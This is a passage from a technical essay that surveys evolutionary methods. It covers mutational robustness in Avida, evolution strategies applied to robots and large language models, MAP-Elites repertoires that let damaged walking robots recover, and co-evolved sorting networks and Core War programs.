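| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The two growth figures are equal when 1.5 × exp(−0.9U) = exp(−0.4U), which gives U = ln(1.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.81. The grid stays full, so each program's share of it depends only on the ratio of these figures. At U = 1, the slow program leaves 1.10 times as many working descendants per generation as the fast one. By the replicator equation, it would go from half the grid to 87% in 20 generations.

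The model treats d as fixed, but d can also evolve. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, followed programs as they adapted to a high mutation rate. The average effect of a mutation shrank until, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations had no effect. They attribute this to looser linkage between the vital sections of the program. Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population can raise its average fitness this way even while its members copy themselves more slowly.

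The slow program tolerates mutations, but it loses whenever they are rare. The competitions varied only the mutation rate, so they don't show how either program would perform in a different environment.

### Evolution strategies

The same effect appears in neural networks, with the weights in place of the program's code. An evolution strategy, in the form that Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI popularized in 2017, keeps a single network, the parent. In each round it makes N copies and adds random noise to every weight of each copy. It runs the copies, compares their scores, and moves the parent toward the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

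new θ = θ + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

Here θ is the list of the parent's weights and α sets the size of the step. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets the strength of the noise. Zᵢ is the copy's score minus the average score of all copies, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Unlike a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy then discards even the best copies and makes new ones from the updated parent.

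On average, this update improves the mean score of the noisy copies, which isn't the same as improving the parent's own score. Suppose a network has one weight with two good settings, far apart. Around one setting the score is a bell curve of height 1.5 and width 1, and around the other it has height 1.0 and width 5. Copies centred on a peak of height h and width s have an average score of

h × s ÷ √(s² + σ²)

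With σ = 0.5, the narrow peak averages 1.34 and the broad one 1.00. With σ = 2, they average 0.67 and 0.93. The broad peak has the higher average once σ exceeds about 1.17. Noise plays the role that the mutation rate played in Avida. The strategy still has to find the broad peak, since it only moves toward improvements that its copies can reach.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, show how far the average score of a parent's noisy copies can diverge from the parent's own score. One test landscape was a hill with its summit flattened to zero, leaving a high ring around a hole. With strong noise, the evolution strategy put its parent in the middle of the hole, where the score is lowest, because most of the copies then landed on the ring. On another landscape, a ridge that narrowed as it rose, strong noise stopped the strategy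 from climbing to the top.

In their main test, a network of about 167,000 weights had to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. They trained ten networks to a score of about 6,000 with each of three methods: an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adds no noise to the weights. They then made 1,000 noisy versions of each network, ran each version 100 times, and divided the median score by the original network's score.

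Under noise of σ = 0.02, the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks did worst. They were more fragile than TRPO's even under the noise used in their own training, which was about nine times weaker. Lehman and colleagues had to use weaker mutations for the genetic algorithm because stronger ones made training unstable.

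So a population with mutation and selection doesn't automatically produce tolerant networks. A likely reason is that this genetic algorithm kept the top 5% of its population. A fragile network can survive under this rule if a few of its many offspring happen to work, whereas an evolution strategy also counts the failures. The comparison with TRPO needs some care, because the test used the same noise that the evolution strategy had trained with, and TRPO had not. Lehman and colleagues present the result as evidence that the methods find different kinds of solution, and they leave open whether tolerance of weight noise helps against noise in the environment or against new opponents.

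### Language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights using evolution strategies, which had for years seemed impractical for networks with billions of weights. They used only 30 noisy copies per update, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

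The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 55.1%. For a model with half a billion weights, it raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning reached at most 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning hyperparameters separately for each model but used the same setting for every run of the evolution strategy, so the comparison, if anything, favoured reinforcement learning.

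*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes much larger populations practical. Noise for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns normally takes 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL instead multiplies a random column by a random row, which takes 8,192 numbers. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. The sum over many copies can still change the matrix in any direction.

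With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO. It also trained a small language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576. That model predicted text better than a conventionally trained one that saw the same amount of data per step, but took around 180 times as many GPU-hours to train. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) later halved the number of evaluations per noise direction. With equal running time, the new version did better than the original in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none.

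It is less clear whether these models also end up on broad peaks. Qiu and colleagues expect them to, citing Lehman and colleagues. But Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update approaches the ordinary gradient, the direction in which the parent's own score rises fastest, if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. The pull toward broad peaks should then fade, because it depends on copies that land some distance from the parent. In Qiu and colleagues' settings, the copies do land far away, because noise with σ = 0.001 across 7 billion weights has a total length of about 0.001 × √7,000,000,000, or 84.

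*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of noise of this strength during training. Before tuning, the noise left the average score of a 7-billion-weight model roughly unchanged. By the 500th update on small sudoku puzzles, the noisy copies scored several standard deviations below the parent. Training had therefore made the model less tolerant of noise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution strategies simply settle on weights where small changes barely affect the score. The tuned model could still be more tolerant than one tuned by reinforcement learning.

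The parent kept improving even when all 30 copies were worse than it was. An example with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose shifting the weight by x gives a score of 9 + 3x − 4x². The parent scores 9, a copy shifted by +1 scores 8, and a copy shifted by −1 scores 2. Both copies are worse than the parent, but the +1 copy scores higher than the −1 copy, so the update goes in the positive direction. Their Z values are +1 and −1, so the parent moves by α. If α is 0.3, it then scores 9.54. The update improves the score because it is shorter than the noise steps, which were too long to land on an improvement.

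Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a cost in abilities that the score doesn't measure. They tuned a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy matched GRPO's accuracy, but it moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Most of this was aimless. In directions that barely affect the score, the updates are random, and a random walk of T steps covers a distance of about

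α × √(d × T ÷ N)

With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 updates per task and 30 copies, the calculated distance is 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

Despite all this movement, the model could still do the tasks it was being trained on. But its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. A direction that is flat for the training tasks may not be flat for others. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports more severe losses in smaller models. However, when Qiu and colleagues tuned a model to give short answers, they found that an evolution strategy changed its outputs less than GRPO did.

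*Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that so few copies are enough because pretraining leaves a model in a broad basin and relatively few independent directions matter for any one task. *Hyper-ES* (2026), however, argues that direct evolution strategies become ineffective and unstable at this scale. The accuracy results make it hard to accept that these strategies are ineffective in general, but the drift that Hoy and colleagues measured is a real weakness.

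### From new weights to new environments

Some changes in the environment have the same effect on a network as changes to its parameters. Suppose the network's first layer computes Wx + c, where x is the observation, W is a matrix of weights and c is a list of constants called biases. If every observation shifts by a fixed amount b, the layer computes W(x + b) + c, which equals Wx + (c + Wb). This is the same as leaving the observations unchanged and adding Wb to the biases, so a network that tolerates that change to its biases will also tolerate the shift in its observations.

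Other changes are much less like random noise. Reversing the order of the available actions is equivalent to rearranging the last layer's weights, which is a large and very specific change. Stronger gravity generally isn't equivalent to any fixed weight change, because the same actions now have different results.

Even where an equivalent change of weights exists, tolerance of random noise shows only that a network can withstand small steps in any particular direction. In the humanoid test, noise of σ = 0.02 on 167,000 weights had a total length of about 8, but it typically moved the network by only about 0.02 along any one direction chosen in advance. A network could pass that test and still fail after a change much shorter than 8 in the wrong direction. Random noise rarely moves the weights far in such a direction, but an opponent looking for weaknesses might find one.

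In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between weights and environments. Agents faced a sequence of twenty tasks, or two tasks that alternated ten times, and received no signal when the task changed. The changes included shifted observations, altered physics and reversed actions. Nisioti and colleagues scored each method by how well it learned each task minus how much it later forgot.

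An evolution strategy had the best score in eight of 18 settings, by a significant margin over every reinforcement learning method. No reinforcement learning method achieved the reverse in any setting. The evolution strategy also did best on the next task before training on it in ten of the 14 settings where this was measured. A genetic algorithm often learned a new task faster but forgot more than the evolution strategy in every setting.

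Researchers measured the neighbourhood of a solution by adding noise to the weights until half of the noisy copies could no longer do the task. On a pole-balancing task, the evolution strategy's neighbourhoods were 34 times as wide as PPO's, and in three other environments they were 2.7 to 5.6 times as wide. This width measures how far the weights can move before the agent loses its current task, but not whether a solution to the next task lies within that distance.

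Nisioti and colleagues therefore also counted the noisy copies that could do both the current task and the next one. This overlap correlated at 0.77 with the score for learning minus forgetting. The correlation is strong but not very surprising, since an agent has little to learn or forget when the task changes if many of its noisy copies can already do both tasks.

The failures are consistent with this explanation. When the actions reversed in two of the environments, swinging up a jointed pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the evolution strategy learned only one of the two orders. Its noisy copies all scored about the same after the switch, so the scores gave it no direction for improvement. On a running robot whose good solutions are finely tuned, reinforcement learning reached higher scores even when the task did not change. No method could solve an unseen physics puzzle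 when both the robot's body and the best behaviour were different.

The study's appendix also gives evidence against wide neighbourhoods as the explanation for the success of PPO with population-based training, the reinforcement learning method that most often had the best score. In this method, eight learners train in parallel and copies of the best replace the worst. Its neighbourhoods were the widest of any reinforcement learning method, about twice as wide as those of ordinary PPO, but they narrowed during training while its advantage grew.

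The eight learners shared one learner's budget, so each made an eighth of the usual number of updates. Nisioti and colleagues gave a single PPO learner the same reduced number of updates. The table shows the results with shifted observations, on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best learning result. "Kept" is the score on a task after training on the next one.

| | Pendulum, learned | Pendulum, kept | Car, learned | Car, kept |
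|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| PPO with an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Population of eight | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The single learner did about as well as the population, so neither selection nor wide neighbourhoods explain the advantage here. Ordinary PPO gradually lost its ability to learn new tasks, and fewer updates slowed that loss. Selection did help on the running robot, where an eighth of the updates was too few for one learner. With shifted observations, the population reached 0.98, compared with 0.77 for the single learner, because copying the best member made up for the reduced training.

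## A walking robot that recovers from damage by using a stored repertoire

A robot that loses a leg may need completely different behaviour, so a network that tolerates small changes to its weights can still fail. The robot could instead carry a large store of different controllers and, after damage, look for one that doesn't depend on the broken part. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues built such a store for a six-legged robot that had to walk forward as fast as possible.

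### Filling the archive

The store, or archive, came from MAP-Elites, an algorithm in the quality-diversity family, which searches for many solutions that are both good and different from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its general form. The user chooses a performance measure and a few descriptors, which measure how a solution behaves rather than how well it performs. Dividing the range of each descriptor into levels gives a grid of cells, and the archive keeps only the best solution found so far in each cell.

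For the walking robot, performance was the distance covered in five simulated seconds. The descriptors were the shares of time that each leg touched the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Six legs with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A controller was a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joint movements. The algorithm then ran as follows:

1. Simulate 400 random controllers and put each in the cell that matches its leg contacts. If two belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
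2. Pick any stored controller at random and copy it.
3. Give each of the copy's 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
4. Simulate the copy to find its speed and its cell.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or holds a slower controller. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2, for 40 million iterations in total.

Selection therefore acts only within a cell. Suppose a mutation produces a gait that never uses the third leg and is half as fast as the fastest gait found so far. A genetic algorithm that keeps the fastest fifth of its population would probably drop it. MAP-Elites compares it only with gaits that have the same pattern of leg contacts, and keeps it if it is the fastest among them. The robot may need this slower gait if its third leg later breaks.

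MAP-Elites picks parents from the whole archive because a small change to a good solution in one cell often produces a good solution for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which it found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) suggests this happens because high-performing solutions have much in common even when they behave differently, so they lie close together in the space of possible controllers.

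Creating one archive took two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 gaits. About a sixth of the cells stayed empty, either because no gait has their pattern of contacts or because the search didn't find one that does. With 20 million simulations per method, the gaits from MAP-Elites averaged 0.22 metres per second, compared with 0.06 for the best randomly generated gait in each cell.

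### Searching the archive after an injury

The archive records how fast each gait was in a simulation of the intact robot, so after damage these speeds are only first guesses. The robot picks a promising gait, walks for five seconds, measures the distance with a camera, and uses the result to correct its predictions for similar gaits. It does this without trying to work out what is broken.

The corrections come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. It assumes that gaits with similar descriptors will have similar errors. After a trial of gait A, the prediction for any gait x becomes

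new prediction for x = simulated speed of x + w × (measured speed of A − simulated speed of A)

The weight w falls as the distance between the descriptors of x and A grows. With the settings used on the robot, w is almost 1 for A itself, 0.75 at a distance of 0.25, and 0.06 at a distance of 1. After several trials, the model combines all the errors in a similar way.

Suppose gait A is expected to walk at 0.40 metres per second but manages only 0.05 on the damaged robot, an error of −0.35. Gait B differs from A by 0.25 for one leg, and gait C differs from A by 0.5 for each of four legs, so their Euclidean distances from A are 0.25 and 1.

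| Gait | Distance from A | Simulated speed | Prediction after testing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| C | 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

One failure has nearly ruled out B as well, so the robot tries C next. In general, it tests the gait for which predicted speed plus 0.05 times the uncertainty is highest, which slightly favours unfamiliar types of gait. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest prediction in the archive. If C reaches 0.28 and the highest prediction is then 0.30, the robot keeps C, because 90% of 0.30 is 0.27.

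### How well the robot recovered

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. The table compares the median speed after the search with that of a standard hand-designed gait, which moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
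| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took eight trials and 66 seconds, and the slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. Two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

The standard gait is a weak comparison because it cannot change. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cully and colleagues removed them one at a time in simulation. They ran each variant 480 times, covering the loss of each leg in turn. In place of the removed part, one variant used policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes small changes to a controller and adjusts it in the direction that improves the score.

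| Method | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, tested at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive and Gaussian process, without simulated speeds as first guesses | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive and policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process without an archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without an archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

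Most of the improvement came from the archive. Even gaits picked from it at random were far better than those found by any search that started without it, because each stored gait was the best found for its cell during a long simulated search. The Gaussian process helped only when it started from the simulated speeds. But the methods without an archive had no preparation, while the others drew on 40 million simulations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether an archive is the best use of that much simulation.

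The archive was built without using any of the injuries, so these are largely held-out tests. The exception is that the researchers used simulated robots with missing legs to choose how far each correction spreads. That setting changed the median speed by only 12% over the range they tried, so it cannot account for the recovery. An archive made on flat ground also helped damaged simulated robots on slopes of up to 10 degrees, where they found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials. Results were worse on steeper slopes.

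### Many gaits or one adaptable policy

A robot with a repertoire of gaits can keep walking after damage if any of them still works, whereas a robot with a single hardened policy depends on that one policy. Suppose an injury ruins 90% of all gaits. A robot with one gait has a 10% chance of still walking. An archive of 13,000 gaits would still hold about 1,300 that work, and eight random picks would include at least one of them 57% of the time. The archive helps only if its gaits fail for different reasons. If all 13,000 push off with the third leg, they are no better than one gait when that leg breaks.

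A robot that relies on a repertoire may walk badly for a minute while it experiments, whereas a policy trained to handle faults can react at once. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy for a 68 kg four-legged robot by cutting the power to motors in simulation. The policy receives no fault signal. It infers the problem from recent joint and body movements and adjusts the robot's steps 50 times a second. They tested it on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with the real robot, but trained it specifically for power loss. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) falls between these two approaches, using separate expert policies for failures such as the loss of both hind legs.

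The 2015 method's main advantage was that nobody had to foresee the damage. A stored repertoire is no longer the only way to achieve this. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single policy that adapts to locked or damaged limbs without having trained on them. The policy relies on training across a very wide range of randomly generated robot bodies instead of a set of stored gaits. Its memory covers earlier trials, so it too can learn from a failed attempt.

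Repertoires can also hold ways of planning instead of movements. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to build an archive of prompt templates that make an agent plan in different ways. The agent draws on this archive to recover when a task goes wrong.

### Choosing the descriptors

An archive cannot help if it lacks the right behaviour. Cully and colleagues saw this in tests of a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. With 12 of 14 kinds of joint damage, the arm came within 5 cm of the centre of the bin in every run. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the archive lacked the movements it needed. The descriptor was the final position of the gripper, so the archive kept only one way of reaching each point.

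The choice of descriptors had surprisingly little effect on the walking robot's speed. Ten alternatives to leg contact, such as the energy used by each leg or the tilt of the body, gave median speeds within 17% of the original after 17 trials. Six measurements picked at random from a list of 63 came within 4%. But people who understood walking had written that list, so the result does not show that any descriptor would work.

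Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, had a neural network learn the descriptors by compressing measurements such as joint angles and body height into two numbers. Their method, URSA, learned a repertoire in five hours on a real four-legged robot, without a simulator. With the 2015 search procedure added for recovery, it did better than the alternatives in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, though with only two runs of each. In simulation, a method with eight near-optimal gaits coped better than URSA when whole legs failed, which Grillotti and colleagues attribute to many of URSA's gaits relying on the same limbs. People no longer had to define each descriptor, but they still had to decide which measurements to compress. Leaving out the rear legs, for example, would probably reduce the variety of rear-leg movements.

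For robot arms, *QDTraj* (2026) still uses hand-designed descriptors. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) instead used the language model GPT-4o to write them from a description of the task. The model's output listed four moments in the movement and four quantities to measure, such as the gripper's position at first contact. Pairing each moment with each quantity gave 16 descriptors, each with its own grid.

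In simulated mug grasping, Garrabé and colleagues' method found an average of 376 distinct solutions using descriptors from a language model, while a search using a hand-written descriptor found about six. Both counts use the hand-written descriptor to decide which solutions are distinct. For opening a drawer, the averages were 334 and 113. The method also found more ways to push a mug, and tied on turning a tap. Much of the gain may come from having 16 grids instead of one, because the comparison didn't include a search with several hand-written descriptors. When the language model supplied only one descriptor, the method did far better than the hand-written descriptor on grasping, but slightly worse on the drawer.

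### Lucky scores

MAP-Elites normally tests each solution once and keeps the best scorer in each cell until another scores higher, so a lucky score can keep better solutions out for a long time. Suppose 100 gaits tested for the same cell all have a true speed of 0.20, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest recorded speed will be about 0.275. A gait with a true speed of 0.25 then has only about a 20% chance of replacing the lucky one.

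Errors in the descriptors can be worse for damage recovery. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sensor that misclassifies a four-legged gait as a three-legged one. The misclassified gait is faster than any real three-legged gait, so it replaces them in their cell, and the robot has no suitable gait when it loses a leg.

Testing every solution many times, as in the 16-trial averaging for the two-legged walker described earlier, leaves less time to try new ones. Flageat and colleagues' algorithm, Extract-ME, instead uses a quarter of its simulations to retest stored solutions. It removes a solution from its cell, adds the new measurements to the old ones, and puts it back according to the combined results. Each cell also keeps up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the top one's earlier results were lucky. Extract-ME matched or beat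 the best earlier method in every simulated task. Adding the same kind of retesting to an algorithm that combines MAP-Elites with reinforcement learning improved its archives on all three tasks tested, without increasing the total number of simulations.

### From simulation to continuous walking

The search after an injury can also correct for an inaccurate simulator, because it treats any gap between predicted and measured speed the same way, whatever the cause. The undamaged robot typically needed only three trials. But trials can't make up for a simulator so inaccurate that few of the stored gaits work on the real robot. URSA avoids this problem by learning on the real robot, although a person had to carry it back whenever it left the training area. Garrabé and colleagues leave transfer to real robots for future work.

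Short trials can mislead as well, since a gait may work for a few seconds before the robot veers off course or tips over. A failed trial may also leave the robot badly placed for the next one. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses both problems in simulation. Kim first ran gaits for longer on damaged robots to learn which ones last, then used those records to guide short tests after new damage, without resetting the robot between them. On 108 tasks with amputated, broken or locked legs, the final gait scored 0.106 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than the one chosen by a Gaussian process method modelled on the 2015 one. Very poor results were 27.8 percentage points less common.

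The improvements over a robot that kept its original gait were smaller, at 0.086 and 17.6 points, so the 2015-style method did slightly worse on average than making no change. The comparison is unfair to the original method because Kim's version of it had only 24 gaits, all generated around one good gait, while Cully and colleagues had about 13,000 varied ones. Kim's own method also benefited from simulations with the same three types of damage. Still, the result suggests that short tests can do more harm than good when the repertoire is small and its gaits are too similar.

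## Programs evolved against opponents: sorting networks and Core War

Cully and colleagues scored every gait in the same simulation, so the standard for a good gait stayed fixed as the archive filled. Co-evolution has no such fixed standard. Hillis evolved small sorting programs alongside a second population of tests, which gained fitness when the programs failed them (*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, 1990).

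### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. For a list of four numbers, five comparisons are enough: positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. The first four comparisons put the smallest number first and the largest last, and the fifth sorts the middle two.

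A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will also sort every other list. A complete test therefore takes 2⁴ = 16 lists for four numbers and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for sixteen. Some of these lists are much better tests than others. Without its fifth comparison, the four-number network still sorts all 16 lists except 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. Five of the lists, such as 0011, are already in order, so every network leaves them sorted.

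Hillis looked for short networks for sorting 16 numbers, a problem people had competed to solve. His population had 65,536 networks on a grid. Each network had two genes for each of 60 places in its sequence of comparisons. If the two genes matched, the network made one comparison there, and if they differed, it made both, so networks had between 60 and 120 comparisons. The extra length let a network keep working while replacement comparisons evolved. Hillis started every network in the initial population with the same 32 comparisons that begin most of the best known networks.

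At first Hillis scored the networks on random samples of test lists. The better half of the population reproduced, with partners nearby on the grid. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the one Bose and Nelson published in 1962.

Hillis saw two reasons for this. A fairly good network and its relatives would take over a region of the grid, and most changes made that network worse. The tests had also become too easy, because after a few generations nearly all the surviving networks passed most of them. If a network fails on 65 of the 65,536 lists, or about one in a thousand, fifteen random tests will expose the fault only 1.5% of the time. An even chance of finding it takes about 700 tests.

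A sorting network must sort every possible input, so one that fails on even a single input is useless. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to beat the record of 180 comparisons for sorting 31 numbers. One candidate with 179 comparisons sorted all but one of the 28,024 unsorted patterns that could remain after its first 60 comparisons. The agent found nothing better and finished with the record network it had started from.

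### Evolving the tests

Hillis then replaced the random samples with a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and shared a grid location with one network. The network's fitness depended on how many of these lists it sorted, and the parasite's on how many the network failed to sort. Both populations reproduced and mutated in the same way.

| 16-number network | Comparisons |
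|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis, with parasites | 61 |

Parasites help because they lower the fitness of networks that share a common flaw. Suppose 80% of the networks in a region fail on list *a*, the other 20% fail on list *b*, and they are otherwise equally good. Random tests would give both types the same fitness. But a parasite that carries *a* scores against 80% of the networks, while one that carries *b* scores against only 20%. List *a* therefore spreads among the parasites, and the majority type of network becomes less common. A network that passes both lists now has a clear advantage, even if the two lists are a tiny fraction of all possible tests.

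In Hillis's runs without parasites, the population tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. With parasites, he saw no such tendency even after tens of thousands of generations. Each generation also took less computing time, because a few well-chosen tests were enough to evaluate each network.

Hillis describes the runs with parasites as consistently better and faster, but he reports only the best network from each condition, so the size of the typical improvement is unknown. He also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but doesn't report the results. Part of the gain may have come from varying the tests rather than from evolving them.

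Co-evolution did set a record in 1995, when Hugues Juillé used it to find a 45-comparison network for 13 numbers, which nobody has improved on. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* reports shorter networks for 18 to 23 numbers and many larger sizes, but Green's 60-comparison network is still the record for 16.

### How co-evolution fails

A network's score against evolving tests can rise because the network improved or because the tests got easier. Hillis could tell which had happened by running the network on all 65,536 lists. Few games allow such a check, and without one, co-evolution can go wrong with no sign in the scores.

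Cycling can arise in the example with lists *a* and *b* if no network within reach passes both. When list *a* spreads, networks that pass it but fail on *b* take over. List *b* then spreads, and the networks that fail on *a* return. Each change raises fitness at the time, but the population only "chases its own tail" (Watson and Pollack, 2001, *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*). Watson and Pollack add that it is often difficult to know in advance whether a problem contains such cycles.

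Networks can also forget without a circle. Once every network sorts list *a* correctly, parasites that carry it score nothing and die out. A mutation that destroys the ability to sort *a* then doesn't lower a network's score. If each new copy has a 1% chance of such a mutation, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of lineages still have the ability after 100 generations. Parasites carrying *a* can then return and beat networks whose ancestors could sort it.

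Selection can also stop because one side always wins. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, call this disengagement and demonstrate it with a simple game between 25 hosts and 25 parasites. Each host is a string of 100 bits, and its strength is the number of ones. Each parasite has two such strings, and its strength is the number of positions where at least one string has a one. The stronger player wins. With random strings, a host has a strength of about 50 and a parasite about 75, so the parasites have a built-in advantage.

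Both sides improved quickly at first. Then every parasite beat every host, so all the hosts had a score of zero and all the parasites had a perfect score. Selection had no differences to act on, so only mutation changed the populations. Each bit had a 5% chance of flipping, so a host with 90 ones lost 4.5 per generation on average and gained only 0.5. In a typical run, the populations were disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450 and fell back to strengths of about 50 and 75.

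Cartlidge and Bullock addressed this by giving a parasite the highest fitness when its hosts still won 25% of their games. This kept the populations engaged, even when each parasite had three strings. They then co-evolved sorting networks for 13 numbers, with 30 runs per condition. The milder parasites produced clearly better networks in populations of 25, and the advantage shrank as the population grew to 100. That fits their explanation, since a small population is more likely to lose every game by chance. It also suggests that Hillis, with 65,536 networks, was unlikely to have this problem. Cartlidge and Bullock call the sorting result suggestive but not conclusive. A drawback of mild parasites is that they may stop driving the hosts to improve before the hosts are perfect.

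### The hall of fame

In *New methods for competitive coevolution* (1997), Rosin and Belew proposed keeping good individuals from earlier generations in a "hall of fame" and using them as opponents again. If the hall of fame holds list *a* and list *b*, a network must sort both to succeed, even when one is no longer common among current opponents. This may also help with disengagement, because some members of the evolving population may beat an old champion when all of them lose to the current ones. Fictitious play, described earlier, uses past opponents in a similar way.

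Rosin and Belew combined the hall of fame with two other techniques. One selects a strong and varied set of opponents for each round of tests. The other, competitive fitness sharing, gives each opponent a fixed value and divides it among all the members that beat it:

fitness = sum over beaten opponents of 1 ÷ (number of members that beat that opponent)

If 20 members beat opponent X and only one beats opponent Y, each win over X is worth 0.05 and the win over Y is worth 1. A member with a rare ability can therefore survive even if it loses most of its games. Rosin and Belew tested these techniques on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps.

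A hall of fame contains only strategies that the population has already produced, and the stored champions no longer adapt. It also gains a champion every generation. After 1,000 generations, testing one member of the population against every champion takes 1,000 games, so developers often test against a sample of champions.

Some games are simple enough that co-evolution works without such a store. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2024) proved that one co-evolutionary algorithm finds perfect play with high probability in any impartial combinatorial game, a class that includes Nim. For many of these games, the number of practice games needed grows fairly slowly with the number of positions. But there can be a great many positions. Nim with ten heaps of up to nine objects each has ten billion.

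### Core War and Digital Red Queen

Core War, a programming game from 1984, has no known perfect strategy. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same memory, and each tries to outlast the others. The memory is a ring of cells, usually 8,000, each holding one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each program in turn. Programs can overwrite any cell, including their own code and their opponents', and a process dies if it executes a DAT instruction.

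Some Core War programs bomb memory with DAT instructions, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for the opponent before attacking. As a rough rule, copiers beat bombers, bombers beat scanners, and scanners beat copiers, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve Core War programs against a growing list of past champions. A run starts with one opponent. In each round, the model writes new programs and rewrites existing ones. MAP-Elites keeps the best program for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. The best program of the round becomes a champion, joins the opponents, and never changes again.

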